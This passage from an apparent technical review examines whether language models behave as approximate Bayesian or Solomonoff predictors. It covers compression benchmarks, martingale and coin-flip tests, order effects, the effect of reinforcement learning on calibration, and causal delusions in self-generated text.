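These results are good evidence of adaptation to unfamiliar data, but weak evidence of universality. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a predictor can use this without considering all computable patterns. The comparison also leaves out strong adaptive compressors such as PAQ8, which combines the predictions of many simple models. The advantage over LZMA2 on images averages about 1,600 bits per piece. The choice of universal machine alone could change a Solomonoff predictor's loss by that much, so we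 can't tell from these figures how close the model is to M.

### Counting the size of the model

A receiver needs the model to decompress the data, so the last column of the table adds the model's size to that of the compressed file, at two bytes per weight. The largest model's 70 billion weights take 140 gigabytes, or 14,000 per cent of a one-gigabyte dataset. It saves about 0.15 gigabytes more than LZMA2 per gigabyte of Wikipedia text, so it would have to compress nearly a terabyte of similar text to offset its own size. For images, the figure is about 1.4 terabytes.

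The raw rate measures how well the finished predictor deals with new data, which is what the in-context claim is about. The adjusted rate adds the model's size, so it measures whether the model and the data together have a short description. A model can predict well and still have a poor adjusted rate on one gigabyte, because the adjusted rate also counts the information that training built into the predictor before the first symbol arrives. That built-in information is why a comparison with M depends so heavily on which machine M uses.

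For each amount of data, there is a model size that gives the best adjusted rate. Delétang and colleagues found this with small transformers trained on Wikipedia, where larger networks improved the adjusted rate only on larger datasets. The 3.2-million-weight network compressed the Wikipedia data to 17.7 per cent of its original size, counting the size of the network itself, compared with 23.0 per cent for LZMA2. However, the network's training text made up a tenth of the test data.

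According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues extended this result in 2025. Their transformers had at most 20 million weights and compressed a gigabyte of data better than both general and specialised compressors, even when the compressed size included the model. This held only for kinds of data in the training set. For example, a network trained on text and images compressed images from a new collection well but compressed speech badly.

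The transfer to unfamiliar kinds of data must therefore appear somewhere between 20 million and a few billion weights, or depend on differences in the training data. The language models trained on far more text, from more varied sources, though some of the small networks trained on several kinds of data. The review doesn't establish which of these differences matters, and until someone varies them separately, the results can't show that diverse text produces a general predictor.

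### The martingale test

Compression measures how well a model predicts, but many non-Bayesian methods also predict well. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for Bayesian behaviour more directly, by checking whether language models have the martingale property, which TabPFN lacks. A model has this property if its forecasts stay the same on average when it generates further data for itself.

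Suppose 15 of 50 coin flips have come up 1. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the exact probability of a 1 on the next flip is 16/52, or 0.308. The probability is the same for the 75th flip if flips 51 to 74 haven't been observed. If a predictor generates flips 51 to 75 many times, the share of ones across runs should be about 0.308 at every position. If the share drifts towards 0.4, the predictor has changed its forecast without new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

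The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiments, the true biases were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. After observing 50 flips, each model generated either 25 or 100 more. They measured the average drift and the correlations between generated flips, then compared both with the range expected from an exact Bayesian predictor. The choice of prior hardly affects this range after 50 flips.

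With 25 generated flips, most results were within the expected range, except for GPT-4 at biases 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 flips, deviations were more frequent. The models did worse with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Only GPT-3.5 passed the main test there, and it deviated under other settings. In an experiment with invented patients who each had or lacked a symptom and a disease, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated.

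The generated flips also show how uncertain a model is about the coin's bias. Under Bayesian inference, this uncertainty should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. It fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few observations. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 model were closer to the Bayesian rate.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of leaving the coin-flipping pattern at each step will do so at least once in 22 per cent of runs of 25 flips and in 63 per cent of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues therefore made some allowance for approximation by concentrating on short runs and removing outliers. They still concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian.

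That conclusion holds for a Bayesian who is certain that the order of the data doesn't matter. Other Bayesians can fail the test. Suppose a binary source repeats its last symbol with probability 0.7. After a 1, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.7, but the one after that is a 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A predictor that gives these correct probabilities would violate the martingale property.

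Text contains many such sources. A list of results may be followed by commentary, and a series that looks random may follow a pattern. An exact Bayesian predictor for text would still give these possibilities some weight after 50 flips, so its forecast for the 75th flip could differ from its forecast for the 51st. Drift over 100 generated flips is therefore compatible in principle with the account. A deviation is an approximation error only if the exact mixture for text would not show it, and nobody knows what that mixture predicts after 50 flips.

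### Replies on token order

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss, so the violations measure how far real models are from that minimum. This is a correct reading of the theorem, but it also means that the theorem alone implies nothing about any particular model. To claim that existing models are best understood as approximate Bayesians, one has to show that this distance is small.

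In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) try to measure how far transformers depart from Bayesian prediction when examples are reordered. For data such as coin flips, an exact Bayesian predictor gives the same answer whatever the order of the examples, but transformers often change their predictions. Chlon and colleagues argue that this does not simply refute the Bayesian account, because each violation adds a measurable amount to the expected log-loss. Relative to any Bayesian predictor chosen as the reference, the expected extra code length equals the sum of the KL divergences from that predictor's predictions to the model's.

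Predictions that depend on the order of the flips can add very little to a model's loss. After seven ones in ten flips, the KT estimator gives another 1 a probability of 0.682. If a model gives 0.66 for one order of the flips and 0.70 for another, its expected extra loss on the next flip averages about 0.0013 bits. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.68 and reduces the extra loss to about 0.00001 bits. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions, because minus the logarithm is convex.

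Chlon and colleagues report that the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to the plain frequencies in the prompt, the obvious non-Bayesian alternative, and that the difference was greatest when there were few examples. They also trained models from scratch with different positional encodings, and they attribute the order effects to the encoding. If that is right, the effects come mainly from the architecture, so they belong to the representation or optimisation part of the gap.

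Order effects can matter in some uses even when they do little harm on average. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) separates a model's uncertainty about the task from the randomness in the data, which requires the model to behave in a Bayesian way. The paper acknowledges that language models are only approximately Bayesian when they generate long sequences, so its method tries to enforce Bayesian behaviour by encouraging generation that doesn't depend on order and filtering out data that violate the Bayesian assumption.

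### Coin flips since 2025

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) separates a model's prior from its updates. The language models often started with poor estimates of a coin's bias and gave little weight to explicit statements about it. But when they received example flips, their estimates changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The paper attributes most of the remaining error to the priors.

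A bad prior can distort predictions for a long time even if every update is correct. Suppose a model starts as if it had a Beta(7,3) prior, and so gives heads a probability of 0.7. After two heads in ten flips it should give 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a uniform prior. After 20 heads in 100 flips the probabilities are 0.245 and 0.206.

Such a prior is not evidence against the account, because training on text should give a model the prior that fits how coin flips appear in text, which may be quite different from how coins behave. It is harder to explain why models neglect explicit statements that a coin is biased. In text, the results reported after such a statement usually agree with it, so the exact mixture should use it.

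*BayesBench* (2026) tested models over 100 flips of coins with biases 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each flip arrived as a separate turn in a conversation, and the model then predicted the next one. The researchers took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate of the bias and compared it with the exact value under a uniform prior. The estimates for the three coins moved apart as flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, and those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

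With this kind of overconfidence, a larger model can correctly favour heads and still have a higher log-loss than a predictor that ignores the flips. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the exact estimate is 0.745. If the coin's true bias is 0.75, a model that assigns heads a probability of 0.95 has an expected log-loss 0.32 bits per flip higher than that of the true source. For a predictor that always assigns 0.5, the difference is only 0.19 bits.

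However, the test may partly measure how a model interprets the question. Someone who has to name the next flip of a coin that usually lands heads should answer "heads" every time. A model that gives this answer a probability near 1 may therefore be choosing the better answer instead of estimating the coin's bias. A prompt that lists the flips without asking a question would avoid this ambiguity.

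Coin flips also have limited relevance to the training loss, because long strings of them are rare in text and a low average loss guarantees little about rare histories. An error on common kinds of text would be stronger evidence against the account. For example, if combining a language model with a simple adaptive predictor lowered its loss on new documents by 2 per cent, the model's amortisation gap would be at least 2 per cent of its loss. If such an error persisted as models grew and their loss fell, it would be hard to describe the models as approaching the Bayesian mixture.

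### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Most people use models that have been trained further after learning to predict text. Some of this training consists of predicting example answers, which still minimises log-loss, so the KL argument still applies, with the example answers as the new training distribution. Reinforcement learning is different because it adjusts the model to produce answers that earn a high reward, for example because people rate them well or because they are correct.

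Suppose, for example, that the model must name the next flip of the coin that landed heads 75 times in 100, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If it says "heads" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.745q + 0.255(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, whereas log-loss would have led it to q = 0.745.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model π₀, measured by the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. With a penalty of strength β, the best model gives an answer y the probability

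π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the expected reward. In the coin example with β = 0.2, the probability of "heads" rises from 0.745 to 0.97. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood. But a reward need not be the probability of any observation, so the result need not be a correct forecast.

Whether the account still applies after reinforcement learning depends on the reward, which can also be designed to preserve good forecasts. If the model states its forecast as a number and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, the best forecast is again 0.745.

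In experiments with coin flips, Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 followed the martingale property less well than the larger GPT-3 model, and that GPT-4 did worse still. They suggest instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests, as a possible reason. The three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Testing one model before and after each stage of training would separate the effects. Without such a test, a failure in a finished assistant is not clear evidence about what log-loss training produces.

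### Text the model has generated itself

The KL argument assumes that the history comes from the source the predictor is trying to identify. When a model writes an answer, it adds each token to the history and predicts the next one from the extended history. Its own choices then count as evidence, although they contain no new information about the world. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that a 2021 paper by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues calls the resulting errors causal delusions.

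Suppose a door has two buttons, only one of which opens it, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The training transcripts come from experts who know which button works and always press it, so the door opens in every transcript. A predictor that matches these transcripts exactly gives each button a probability of 0.5 and, after either button is pressed, gives a probability of 1 to the door opening.

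When the predictor itself acts, it chooses the left button at random and adds "pressed left" to the history. In the transcripts, a left press showed that left was correct, so the predictor now assigns probability 1 to the door opening, although the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the predictor's own action as an intervention, so that the choice leaves the probabilities unchanged and only the door's response counts as evidence.

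The predictor in this example has no amortisation gap, because it matches the training distribution perfectly, so more training on the same transcripts would not help. It also passes the martingale test, since the two buttons are equally likely and its average forecast for each stays at one half. A model can therefore pass that test and still make this error.

The same thing can happen in ordinary prose. Authors who give a person's date of birth have usually looked it up. A model that gives several dates some probability may pick one at random, then continue as if the text came from an author who knew it, so the rest of the passage can be consistent and wrong. If the training text contained many guesses, a stated date would be weaker evidence that the author knew it, and the exact mixture would rely on it less.

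*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* presents learning from the consequences of one's own actions as the way to correct such errors. On this view, reinforcement learning has a role that log-loss training on fixed text can't fill. The review also describes a later proposal by Ortega that extends Solomonoff induction to interaction. Its hypotheses are programs that generate whole histories of actions and observations, and their weights change only in response to the observations. Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's actions and those of the intended target is finite. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, and implementing it would require training in environments where the model can act.
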